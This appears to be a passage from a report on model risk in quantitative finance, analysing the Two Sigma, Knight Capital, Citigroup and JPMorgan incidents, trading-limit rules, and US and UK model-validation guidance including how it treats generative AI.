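An auditor should compare the log of model changes with the tickets staff filed. If the database shows 40 changes in a month and staff filed 25 tickets, the auditor should ask about the other 15. Researchers who can edit the log can erase a change along with its record, and the alleged cover-up at Two Sigma is a good reason to keep the log on a system they cannot write to.

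Researchers also change parameters to fix faults, and requiring a second approval could leave a fault in place for hours or days. To avoid this delay, a firm can allow emergency changes that take effect immediately but expire after a day unless someone else approves them.

The measures would also miss some problems. If a researcher wins approval with misleading test data, as prosecutors allege, the live model will match the approved one and still be wrong. To catch this, a colleague would have to repeat the tests on data that the researcher did not supply. Approval also does not guarantee that a firm will install new software correctly, as the broker Knight Capital discovered in 2012. Finally, comparing versions will not reveal whether an unchanged model is worthless.

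### The adviser's legal duties

The SEC did not have to prove that Two Sigma intended to harm anyone. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an adviser owes its clients duties of care and loyalty, and negligence is enough to violate one of the Act's antifraud provisions. The SEC alleged that Two Sigma knew its models could be changed without approval, used them to invest clients' money anyway, and took more than four years to deal with the weakness.

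A separate SEC rule requires advisers to adopt and implement written procedures reasonably designed to prevent violations, and to review them every year. The rule has no specific requirements for protecting a database of parameters, but the procedures of a firm that trades by model are hardly adequate if they leave the models' settings open to many of its staff. The ticket procedure also shows why the rule covers implementation, since a written procedure doesn't protect anyone unless someone follows up on it. The SEC also found that the firm had failed to supervise the researcher.

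Employees had identified this particular weakness, an accident had confirmed it, and restricting who can edit a database is an ordinary precaution. These facts weaken the objection that every large firm has many known software weaknesses and a regulator can always pick out the one that later caused harm. Pittman made a related argument about coding errors in the AXA Rosenberg case, where it was stronger. Two Sigma's clients lost less than AXA Rosenberg's, but its penalty was more than three times AXA Rosenberg's $25 million, perhaps partly because it failed to act for years.

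The settlement also covered a violation of the SEC's whistleblower protection rule, which forbids impeding people from reporting possible violations to the agency. Two Sigma's separation agreements required departing employees to state that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. An employee who had filed one would have had to lie, reveal it or refuse to sign. Such a clause is especially unwelcome at a secretive firm, where employees may be the only people who can tell a regulator that a control is missing.

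### What outside investors could have seen

As at AXA Rosenberg, investors had little chance of finding the problem in their returns. The $165 million shortfall was about 0.3% of the $60 billion the firm managed. Investors would probably have put even a shortfall of about 3% in a single fund down to chance, and those in the funds that gained had less reason still to ask questions.

A change in risk is easier to detect than a change in average return. With a year of daily returns, an investor can estimate volatility to within about 5% of its value, so a rise from 8% to 10% would be noticeable. The investor could not have identified the cause from the rise alone, especially in 2022, when markets were turbulent. The SEC alleges that Wu's changes altered the amounts, concentrations and frequencies of the firm's trades. If the manager had stated in advance the ranges it expected for portfolio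 turnover and position sizes, a client with a separately managed account could have compared them with the custodian's records.

Questions about access would have been more useful than any of this. An allocator could have asked how many people could change a live parameter without a second person's approval. Before August 2023, the truthful answer was "many". The allocator could then have picked a model at random and asked for the record of its last change and the approver's name. Two Sigma could have answered both requests without disclosing a signal. Carlton Fields' *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprints* similarly advises funds that rely on another firm's models to consider checking how that firm protects the models.

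Investors did have one public warning about management. In a March 2023 regulatory filing, Two Sigma disclosed that its founders, John Overdeck and David Siegel, disagreed over its organization and succession, and that the tension was affecting employees' ability to do important research and engineering projects. In his petition, Wu blames the weak controls on this feud, which helps his defense. The filing does not show that the feud delayed fixing the database, but it gave investors a good reason to ask which engineering projects had stalled.

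The founders' dispute was still going on in October 2026, when Hedgeweek's *Two Sigma executive to exit amid ongoing founders' dispute* described Two Sigma as an $85 billion firm. AXA Rosenberg, by contrast, lost most of its assets within a year of disclosing its error. Two Sigma told its clients about two months after finding the changes, while AXA Rosenberg waited more than nine months, though investment performance probably also influenced which clients stayed.

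## Knight Capital: limits that stop a faulty program

Even a properly approved change to a program can be installed incorrectly. Knight Capital Americas, a broker in Jersey City, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. In about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, it built up positions that cost it more than $460 million, because a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The fault was in an order router, which splits customers' orders and sends them to exchanges, but the limits that would have contained it also work on models that pick stocks.

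### One server out of eight

The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new program for small investors' orders that day, and Knight had written code to let its customers take part. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

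The router takes a customer's order, say to buy 1,000 shares, and sends out smaller orders until it has bought them all. Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. When technicians installed the new code in stages from 27 July 2012, one of them missed a server. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

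On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept trading with no counter to stop it. It made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight ended with about $3.5 billion of stock in 80 companies and short positions totalling about $3.15 billion in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume and the price moved by over 10%.

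Before the market opened at 9:30 a.m., an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", starting at about 8:01. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. A reader who knew that Knight had retired Power Peg nine years earlier would have had good reason to ask why the name was appearing.

Senior staff noticed the positions building up at the open, but they had no instructions on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The technology team searched for the fault while the router kept trading. While trying to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and this activated Power Peg on those servers too. Disconnecting the router would have been safer and would not have required anyone to understand the fault.

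### The market access rule, control by control

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of accident in November 2010. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. It covers a broker's own trades and those of clients, such as hedge funds, that trade through its connection.

| What the rule requires | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit | Position limits with no automatic link to the router |
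| Block orders with a mistaken price or size, and duplicate orders | A price limit that did not cover the 212 orders |
| Keep a written description of the controls | An incomplete and partly inaccurate document |
| Review the controls at least once a year, with a certificate from the chief executive | Reviews that overlooked the router, and a defective certificate |

A limit on the size of each order would have done little at Knight, because the average trade was only about 100 shares. The rule therefore also requires checks on orders over a short period. Knight's router was making about 1,500 trades a second and traded an average of nearly 1.9 million shares for each small retail order. A control that compared the number of shares in outgoing orders with the number customers had asked for would have caught the fault almost at once.

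Knight's price limit kept orders within 9.5% of the best market price when the customer's order arrived. It did not apply to orders that came in before the open for the opening auction, as all 212 orders did.

The broker must run the controls itself, so a hedge fund cannot switch off a limit that restricts its trading. JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* describes a narrow exception for some of the controls that enforce trading regulations. The broker may assign these by contract to a client that is also a broker, if that client is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account.

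The yearly certificate is meant to make senior management answerable for these controls. Knight's compliance staff had prepared for the rule mainly by listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked, which could not reveal missing controls. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, when he should have certified that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error he had not noticed.

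FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for the certificate. A compliance officer who knows nothing about the trading strategy can run one such test by sending an oversized order through a copy of the system and checking whether it is blocked.

Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes. It repaired the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders too. After the 2012 loss, Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC (2013)). It settled without admitting or denying the findings.

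### What a cap on total exposure would have saved

Knight had a limit that could have prevented almost the whole loss. Trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order went into a holding account with a position limit of $2 million, but exceeding that limit triggered no automatic action. The screen that staff used to monitor positions did not display limits, and its figures fell behind when trading was heavy.

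Knight's unwanted purchases and short sales came to $6.65 billion in total, and it lost about 6.9% of that amount. If the positions grew at a steady pace, they grew by about $148 million a minute. An automatic cap would then have had roughly these effects:

| Cap on total positions | Time until the cap blocks new orders | Loss at 6.9% |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Under 1 second | $0.14 million |
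| $50 million | 20 seconds | $3.5 million |
| $500 million | 3.4 minutes | $35 million |
| None | 45 minutes (manual stop) | $460 million |

The losses in the first three rows are probably too high, since a smaller position moves prices less and is cheaper to close. A broker of Knight's size would need a firm-wide cap well above $2 million for its ordinary business, but it can still set tight caps on individual accounts, particularly one that should be nearly empty.

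A position limit has to count orders waiting at exchanges as well as completed trades. Suppose an account holds $1.9 million of stock under a $2 million limit and has another $10 million of orders waiting. A control that counts only completed trades will let the account send more orders, even though filling the waiting ones would take it to nearly six times its limit. Knight's position limits had this weakness. Yet the firm knew how to build an automatic stop, because some strategies at one of its trading groups already shut down automatically when they passed their loss limits.

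### Citigroup's $444 billion order

Citigroup's London broker did have automatic blocks when one of its traders made a mistake ten years later, on 2 May 2022. The trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the one for the dollar value. One unit cost about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

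The trader checked the total, but a data feed was unavailable and the software used −1 in place of the index price. The total therefore appeared as −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale of $58 million.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) traced the order through Citigroup's systems. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives these amounts:

| Stage | Amount stopped | Amount left |
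|---|---|---|
| Order as typed | – | $444 billion |
| Blocks on individual stocks | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Missing data and closed markets | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Suspensions once trading had begun | $163 billion | about $25 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, about 14 minutes after placing the order. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

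Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design* credits automated systems with blocking 95% of the order. That figure is accurate but makes the controls look better than they were, because the remaining 5% was still more than 400 times what the trader had meant to sell. The $7 billion in the third row stopped partly because it was a holiday in some markets. The damage was limited mainly because the trading algorithm was spreading the sales over the whole day.

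At Citigroup, a trader could override a soft block but not a hard one. The order set off 711 warnings in a window that showed 18 at a time, and the trader overrode all the soft ones without scrolling down. A final confirmation box showed the true remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Citigroup's hard block on single stocks was set at $2 billion, so 291 orders averaging about $670 million each were not blocked. Its London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket of stocks, though its New York desk had had one since 2013. The FCA found that such a block would have stopped the entire order. A limit that the London desk already used for orders sent straight to exchanges would also have stopped it. That limit rejected any order above 95% of a stock's average daily trading volume, but Citigroup had not applied it to orders that went through its algorithms.

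Human monitoring helped very little. One team received 284 alerts about large orders and did not pass them on. As the market fell, it phoned trading desks and read the news to find out why. Another team raised the matter by email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

The two UK regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £61.6 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly criticized the firm's trading controls since 2018, according to its *Final Notice* (2024). It also found that Citigroup had tested each system separately but never followed an order through all of them. A test order with an absurd value, sent from the trader's screen to a dummy exchange, would have exposed the missing block.

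### European and UK rules

The European Union's rules, set out in a law called MiFID II and a detailed standard called RTS 6, put duties on the firm that runs a trading algorithm as well as on brokers. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. A firm must test an algorithm before using it and again after any material change. It must also assess its own compliance every year and be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once (the "kill function").

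The standard requires a firm to apply limits before an order leaves, and CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* names price limits, maximum order values and volumes, caps on the number of messages, and throttles on repeated execution. A repeated-execution throttle disables a strategy after a set number of repetitions until a staff member turns it back on. Knight's router most obviously lacked this control. The required testing would have helped less against the installation error, because the new code itself worked. A retest in 2005, after Knight moved the counter, could have revealed the fault in Power Peg.

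If a fund that is not an authorized investment firm trades through a broker's connection, the European rules make the broker solely responsible for compliance. The result is close to the American one, since the broker applies the limits.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. It found that all ten had adequate limits on outgoing orders, and that many applied them on an internal server that no order could bypass. The governance around the limits was weaker. Some firms had not recorded who was responsible for them, some had out-of-date policies, and some left whole topics out of their self-assessments. Some tests covered too narrow a range of market conditions, and firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendors' testing.

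Compliance staff at some of the firms had a weak understanding of the controls, although RTS 6 requires them to know in general terms how their firm's algorithms operate. The FCA gave every firm individual feedback and required formal attestations of progress from two of them, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). Ten trading firms are a small sample, and hedge funds may be better or worse.

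The basic duties have changed little as of late 2026. In the United States, DFIN's *SEC Rule 15c3-5* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide from March, describes the rule much as the SEC adopted it. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) is non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator. It followed a 2024 check of firms' order limits, prompted by the crash in Nordic share prices that Citigroup's order had set off. The check found that most firms had such limits but that their quality varied.

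The briefing says that retraining a machine-learning model may call for new tests, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change. A firm that rents an algorithm must also be able to suspend it without the vendor's consent. The underlying EU rules do not mention artificial intelligence, but regulators expect firms to cover it in the annual self-assessment, according to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing*.

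In the UK, the FCA proposed in summer 2026 to move the related rules for exchanges into its own handbook (A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*). Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said in June that the Bank was exploring kill switches for the whole market in case faulty AI systems threaten financial stability (FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*).

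### The cost of stopping a sound model

Tighter limits stop more faulty programs, but they also stop more sound ones, especially when markets move fast. Citigroup suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, the firm raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile.

That decision was defensible at the time. If a stock's daily volatility is 2% and its returns follow a bell curve, it ends the day more than 5% from where it started about one day in 80. If volatility triples to 6%, that happens two days in five, and the control would often interrupt legitimate orders. Raising the threshold to 15% brings the rate back to one day in 80.

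Citigroup should have reviewed the threshold, which it left at 15% for more than two years. On the day of the mistaken order, this control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. Citigroup could have tied the threshold to recent volatility, for example 2.5 times daily volatility, so that it tightened again as markets calmed. The volatility calculation should leave out the current day, because a faulty program could otherwise loosen its own limit by moving prices.

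A short interruption in trading usually costs little. A model that earns $25 million a year makes about $15,000 in an average trading hour. Even if a stop in a fast market costs ten times that, a loss the size of Knight's would equal the cost of about 3,000 unnecessary stops. A long interruption can cost far more, for example if the fund misses a rebound like the one in August 2007.

Stopping halfway through a set of trades creates its own risk. Suppose a market-neutral fund is reducing its positions and has sold $20 million of stock when a limit halts its trading, before it can buy back $20 million of its shorts. The fund is now net short $20 million and would lose $1 million if the market rose 5%.

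Citigroup had a similar problem in May 2018. The firm had to buy and sell the same block of shares at the closing price, and the exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff resubmitted part of the purchase but did not notice the rejected sale in time. The unmatched purchase pushed up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

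A firm can reduce these costs by making most limits pause trading instead of ending it, and by giving someone other than the trader the authority to resume within minutes. That person needs to know what the program was supposed to do, such as which trades belong together, but not the reasons for the trades.

### Losses that stay within the limits

Limits on orders catch trading that is too large, too fast or too far from the market price, but a bad model can lose money without doing any of these. Suppose a model that never holds more than $50 million of stock loses 0.05% of that amount, or $25,000, each day. The daily loss is easy to mistake for bad luck, but it adds up to about $6.3 million in a year. In the earlier table, a fault like Knight's under the same cap would have cost $3.5 million.

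AXA Rosenberg's portfolios could have passed every check in this section for two and a half years, because each trade could be of ordinary size and at the market price even though the optimizer was not accounting for industry risk. Most trades by the altered models at Two Sigma would probably have passed too. A limit on accumulated losses, like those that multi-manager funds set for their trading teams, would stop a model that loses slowly only after it had lost the full amount allowed.

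## SR 11-7 and its 2026 replacement: rules for checking bank models

Limits on orders reveal little about whether a model works, so someone also has to test the model itself. In April 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on how banks should do this. The guidance is usually called SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which is shorter and gives each bank more discretion.

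Neither document applies to an independent hedge fund. In its 2011 cover letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the Federal Reserve addressed the banking organizations it supervises, and the OCC addressed its own banks. A hedge-fund manager answers to the SEC, under the duties of care and loyalty described earlier.

The guidance could still affect funds indirectly. The regulators listed "managing client assets" among the uses of models, so a bank that ran a quantitative fund through its asset-management arm had reason to treat the fund's model like its other models. The guidance also covered the models that a bank acting as a prime broker uses to estimate how much a client's portfolio could lose, but not the client's trading model. The bank's reviewers would check whether the collateral could cover the losses from a bad week, which they can do without knowing whether the fund's signals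 work.

### One trading model, step by step

Suppose a bank's asset-management arm wants to invest $2 billion of clients' money using a model that forecasts next month's return for each of 500 stocks. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) would have called for the following steps.

The bank first enters the model in an inventory of all the models it uses, is developing or has recently retired. The entry records the model's purpose, inputs, outputs and restrictions, the people responsible for it, the dates of past and planned reviews, and any other models whose outputs it uses. AXA Rosenberg's error arose where a risk model passed its estimates to an optimizer. An entry that included the units of each estimate would have shown a reviewer what to check.

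The bank then validates the model by testing whether it works as intended and where it fails. The testers should generally be people who did not build the model and have no stake in its approval. They start with its conceptual soundness, which covers the theory, the choice of variables, the data and the developers' own tests. They also change the inputs slightly to see how much the forecast moves. If raising one company's reported profit by 1% moves its forecast return from 0.80% to 3%, rather than to something like 0.81%, the model is unstable or contains a fault.

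Monitoring continues as long as the bank uses the model. Staff check that the data are still accurate, that only approved people can change the code, and that every change is logged. They also record each time a portfolio manager overrides the model. If the overrides consistently improve the results, the model probably needs work.

Monitoring includes benchmarking, in which staff compare the model with another one, such as a simple rule that ranks stocks by cheapness and recent returns. If the two sets of forecasts have had a correlation of 0.6 for a year and it drops to 0.1 in a week, staff should check whether an input has changed. The regulators warned against reading too much into such comparisons, because the benchmark itself may be wrong and close agreement can give false comfort.

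The last part of validation is outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what then happened. One form of it is back-testing, which the 2011 guidance defines as comparing forecasts with actual results from a period not used to develop the model. Banks therefore use the term differently from funds. The regulators added that good results on data held back during development are no substitute for back-testing.

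Outcomes analysis can take years to confirm or reject a return forecast, just as a fund's live record can take years to prove skill. Risk forecasts are much easier to test. Sixty daily returns are enough to estimate volatility to within about 9%, so a validator can tell within a quarter if a model is underestimating risk by half.

All of this depends on what the regulators called effective challenge, meaning critical review by people who can get a model changed. Reviewers need incentives to find problems, the competence to recognize them, and enough influence to make the bank act. If the validators find that the stock model used company accounts before they were published, they should be able to block it, or cap it at, say, $50 million until the developers fix it. The researcher who found AXA Rosenberg's coding error had the competence and the will but lacked the influence to overrule the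 firm's founder.

The regulators did not think a bank could rely on users to challenge the model. Users know the business, but they are less likely to question a result that favors them. A trading desk has this conflict of interest when it judges a model that measures the desk's own risk.

### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

Losses at JPMorgan Chase tested the 2011 guidance within a year. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its surplus deposits, had built up a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. The positions were so large that one trader became known as the "London Whale". JPMorgan eventually lost about $6.2 billion.

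The office's limits relied partly on value-at-risk, or VaR, the loss a portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days. A portfolio with a one-day 95% VaR of $100 million should lose more than that on about one day in 20. VaR doesn't measure how much more it might lose on those days.

On 30 January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office switched to a new VaR model, and its reported VaR fell by about half, according to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* (Metrick, 2019). The bank's Model Review Group had approved the model. After the losses, the group reviewed it again and found that it had not been automated and contained several errors. Baseline Scenario's *The Importance of Excel* (2013) quotes the bank's description of one error, in which a spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average.

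Suppose a rate rises from 1.00% to 1.10%, a change of 0.10 points. Dividing that change by the average of the two rates, 1.05%, gives the correct relative change of 9.5%. The spreadsheet divided by their sum, 2.10%, which gives 4.8%. Because the sum of two numbers is always twice their average, this halved every relative change and therefore the estimated volatility. Campbell (2016), in *How to Keep Your Spreadsheets Out of the Headlines*, concludes that the error led to a significant understatement of the trading risk.

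The error may not explain the entire halving of VaR. The bank said only that the error "likely" halved the volatility estimate and lowered VaR, and a new method can also reduce VaR for legitimate reasons.

Several checks in the 2011 guidance could have exposed the problem. The regulators had warned that spreadsheets were particularly prone to error. A reviewer who knew the intended formula could have recomputed one row by hand, without knowing why the traders held their positions. The regulators had also asked banks to test an old model and its replacement side by side against actual results. JPMorgan's two models produced very different risk figures for the same portfolio, so in such a test someone would have had to explain which assumption caused the gap.

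Outcomes analysis would have taken longer, but it needs only the daily profits and losses and the daily VaR. If returns follow a bell curve, a 95% VaR at half its proper level is exceeded on about 21% of days instead of 5%. This is what a risk committee would see:

| Period | Expected breaches, correct VaR | Expected breaches, halved VaR | Alarm level | False alarms | Chance of catching the halved VaR |
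|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trading days | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.6% | 61% |
| 60 trading days | 3 | 12 | 7 | 3% | 97% |

The bank stopped the trading less than eight weeks after it began using the new model, so this test might have given a warning before then, though probably not in the first few weeks. The test also depends on traders reporting profits and losses honestly. In July 2012 JPMorgan restated its first-quarter results because it had lost confidence in the traders' valuations of their positions. If traders report a $120 million loss as $80 million, that day's loss wrongly appears to be within a VaR of $100 million.

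The trading finally stopped because of a much cruder limit, which capped how much the portfolio could lose if credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, widened by 10%. The portfolio breached the limit on 22 March. Metrick reports that the chief investment officer learned of the breach the next day and ordered an immediate halt. The size of the hypothetical move was fixed in advance, so a faulty volatility estimate could not shrink it. An allocator can ask a hedge fund for the same kind of figure, such as its loss if momentum stocks fell 10%, without seeing the fund's risk model.

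Metrick writes that the traders and their managers disregarded several other risk measures and limits during the quarter. They might have disregarded a correct VaR too, so the spreadsheet error cannot be blamed for the whole loss. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) describes the office's judgment, execution and escalation of problems as poor.

The guidance was mostly sound, but JPMorgan did not follow it. The bank had a review group and a formal approval, yet it used a manually operated spreadsheet to measure a huge portfolio's risk. The regulators had also let each bank decide how rigorous a review should be, so a bank could hold the required meeting and sign the required form without recalculating any numbers. Better wording would help only a little. To catch this, an examiner would have had to pick an approved model and ask to see the recalculation.

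### What SR 26-2 changed

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the three parts of validation and the idea of effective challenge. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may also need it.

Above that size, the effort spent checking a model should depend on its importance, which the agencies call materiality. Materiality combines the model's exposure, such as the size of the portfolio it affects, with its purpose. A model used to manage $5 billion deserves more attention than one used to manage $5 million. The purpose of a VaR model counts as important whatever the size of the portfolio, because the bank uses the model to control financial risk. JPMorgan therefore could not have used the new approach to justify a light review of its VaR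 model.

The agencies also state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with the guidance. They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model risk management. An examiner who finds an unvalidated model therefore has to explain why the model endangers the bank, not just cite the guidance. The agencies had already adopted general rules in 2021 that bar examiners from criticizing a bank merely for departing from guidance, and SR 26-2 cites those rules in a footnote.

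The changes to the detailed advice may matter more in practice:

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Who validates | Generally people with no part in building or using it | Rigor matters more than the organization chart |
| Changes to code | Only approved people, with every change logged | No specific advice |
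| Replacing a model | Test the old and new versions side by side | No specific advice |
| Spreadsheets | Particularly prone to model risk | Simple arithmetic in them is outside the definition of a model |

Reviewers still need "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" under the new text, so the second row shows a change of emphasis. The change in the third row is harder to defend. Two Sigma's clients lost money because many employees could alter live parameters. A rule on who may change a model is inexpensive, easy to audit and useful at a bank of any size.

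The spreadsheet exclusion is reasonable for a sheet that adds up travel expenses. JPMorgan's VaR model would still count as a model, even though it ran in Excel, because it used statistical theory to estimate risk. But its best-known error was in a subtraction followed by a division. A bank that treated each spreadsheet separately could decide that the sheet with the error contained only simple arithmetic and needed no validation. To avoid this, the bank should validate the whole calculation, from the market data to the final risk figure.

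### Models that nobody can fully explain

In 2011 the regulators wanted published research and sound industry practice to support a model's theory in most cases. A bank would have struggled to meet that standard with Renaissance's unexplained signals. The less strict 2026 text says that evaluating the theory may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others.

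An interpretability measure describes how a model behaves without requiring anyone to read its parameters. One common method is to shuffle the values of one input and measure how much the forecasts worsen. Suppose a stock model's forecasts have a correlation of 0.05 with the following month's returns. When the validator shuffles the column of recent returns, so that each company gets another company's figure, the correlation drops to 0.01. Most of the model's forecasting ability evidently came from recent returns. If its developers had described it as a search for cheap companies, the validator would ask them to explain the discrepancy.

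Shuffling one input at a time to measure how much a model relies on it can mislead when inputs overlap. If a model uses both eleven-month and twelve-month returns, shuffling one may change little because the other contains nearly the same information. Each input then looks unimportant, even though the whole forecast may depend on the pair. The validator should shuffle related inputs together. Even a correct result shows only which inputs the model relies on, not whether they will keep working, and a signal such as momentum can stop working after the model has relied on it for years.

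Benchmarking has a different weakness, which is that it can't show whether a difference between two models' forecasts is a discovery or an error. And if a neural network's forecasts closely match those of a two-variable formula, the bank may as well use the formula. Benchmarking still helps narrow the question, as it did when Nagel compared a complex forecasting model with a simple average.

The agencies are right that a validator may learn more from such tests than from a theory written to satisfy a committee, because developers can invent an economic explanation for almost any pattern. But a bank that does not require a theory has to rely more on outcomes, and it takes years of outcomes to confirm a return forecast. In the meantime, the bank should limit how much money an unexplained model controls. The 2026 guidance suggests a similar precaution when a bank has to use a model before it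 finishes validating it. Some asset managers have gone further. BlackRock, for example, shelved models that its managers could not explain.

### Bought-in models

A bank that buys or rents a model from a vendor is in much the same position as an allocator, because the vendor may withhold the code, data and method as trade secrets. The 2026 guidance acknowledges this but still expects banks to validate such models and monitor their results.

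How much a bank can test a vendor's model depends on the access the vendor allows. If the bank can submit its own inputs, it can test the model without seeing the code. For example, it can enter a real company's data, then double the debt and see whether the forecast changes in a plausible direction. It can also leave out a price or enter a company from an unfamiliar industry. If the vendor only sends a list of forecasts each morning, the bank can record them and compare them with a benchmark and, later, with market results.

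In 2011 the regulators had already advised banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking when a vendor withheld its code. They also expected banks to obtain the vendor's test results and a clear statement of the model's limitations, and to have a plan in case the vendor went out of business. The 2026 text omits the contingency-plan provision and says less about what vendors should provide.

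The guidance tells banks to understand a vendor model's design and development data, while acknowledging that they may not receive the data or the methodology. A bank can do both if the vendor describes data that it will not share. The bank can ask which years the data cover, where they came from, and whether they include companies that later went bankrupt. The years are the most valuable to know, because the bank can count only later years as out-of-sample. If the vendor will not reveal even the dates, the bank can trust only the forecasts it receives after signing the contract.

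A buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs, when it can make the purchase conditional on a trial period, notice of each new version, and the right to run test inputs. Allocators can ask hedge funds for the first two, but would probably have to settle for less on the third.

### The missing rules for generative AI

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". SR 26-2 therefore excludes a language model that reads the news and recommends stocks, but it still covers a neural network that forecasts returns from prices and company accounts, because that network is neither generative nor agentic.

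Many systems combine the two. Suppose a language model rates each day's news about a company from −1 to 1, and an ordinary regression turns the ratings into a return forecast. The regression is covered, and its validators have to consider the quality of its inputs, so they have a reason to test the ratings. They could give the language model the same article ten times and see whether the rating changes. If the language model chose the trades directly, the guidance would not call for this test, although the agencies expect banks to choose suitable controls as part of their general risk management.

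As a result, the models that are hardest to interpret now have the least specific guidance. The agencies had a fair reason to avoid detailed rules for technology that changes every few months. But several of the older requirements would have carried over easily, such as listing each system in the inventory, recording each new version, and comparing its forecasts with results. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, said the agencies planned to ask soon for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

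### Realism or weaker discipline

Randall Guynn, the Federal Reserve's director of supervision, told examiners that the revision drew on fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modeling. In his letter, he described practices that "appropriately vary" with a bank's risks and use of models. James Gallagher, the OCC's chief national bank examiner, made the same argument in the bulletin. The OCC had already told small banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require them to validate every model annually.

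They have a point about how banks use their reviewers' time. Suppose a bank has 1,000 models and each takes one person two weeks to review. Reviewing all of them every year takes 2,000 weeks, or about 43 full-time staff if each works 46 weeks. If the bank reviews the 100 most important models every year and the rest every four years, it needs only about 14. The other 29 people could recalculate spreadsheets and test the important models properly. But if the bank lays them off, the change will only have cut its oversight by about two-thirds.

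The 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC already contains the case against the revision. The regulators wanted regular reviews partly because a model can look safest just before it fails. They warned that in calm periods, risk estimates can become too optimistic and the available data may not reflect more stressful conditions. The quantitative funds of early 2007 fit that description. A bank that sets its review schedule by a model's recent performance would have reviewed those funds' models least often when they were most dangerous.

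A bank also has an incentive to classify models as unimportant, since that saves money and avoids delays. Under SR 26-2, banks should watch for models that become material later, which is sensible but easy to neglect. A trading model approved for $10 million can control $1 billion two years later with no change to its code. A bank can make the approval expire automatically once the model controls more than a set amount, so that nobody has to remember to reclassify it.

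On balance, matching the amount of checking to a model's importance is an improvement, but the agencies could have done this and still kept the 2011 advice on code changes and parallel tests, which is specific enough for an auditor to verify. Well-run banks will probably continue those checks, so the revision will make the most difference at banks that wanted a reason to stop. JPMorgan's example suggests that even the longer 2011 guidance did little to restrain such banks.

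### The UK's approach

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority published SS1/23, a set of principles on managing model risk, in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. It applies to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Like the American agencies' guidance, it does not cover independent hedge funds.

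SS1/23 has five principles, covering the identification and ranking of models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk. It defines a model more broadly than the 2026 American guidance does, and includes models with qualitative output, such as a written rating. Under SS1/23, firms should also consider similar controls for important rule-based calculations outside the definition. As published, SS1/23 does not exclude generative AI. At a bank that operates in both countries, a language model that rates companies could therefore be covered by the British principles but not by the American guidance.

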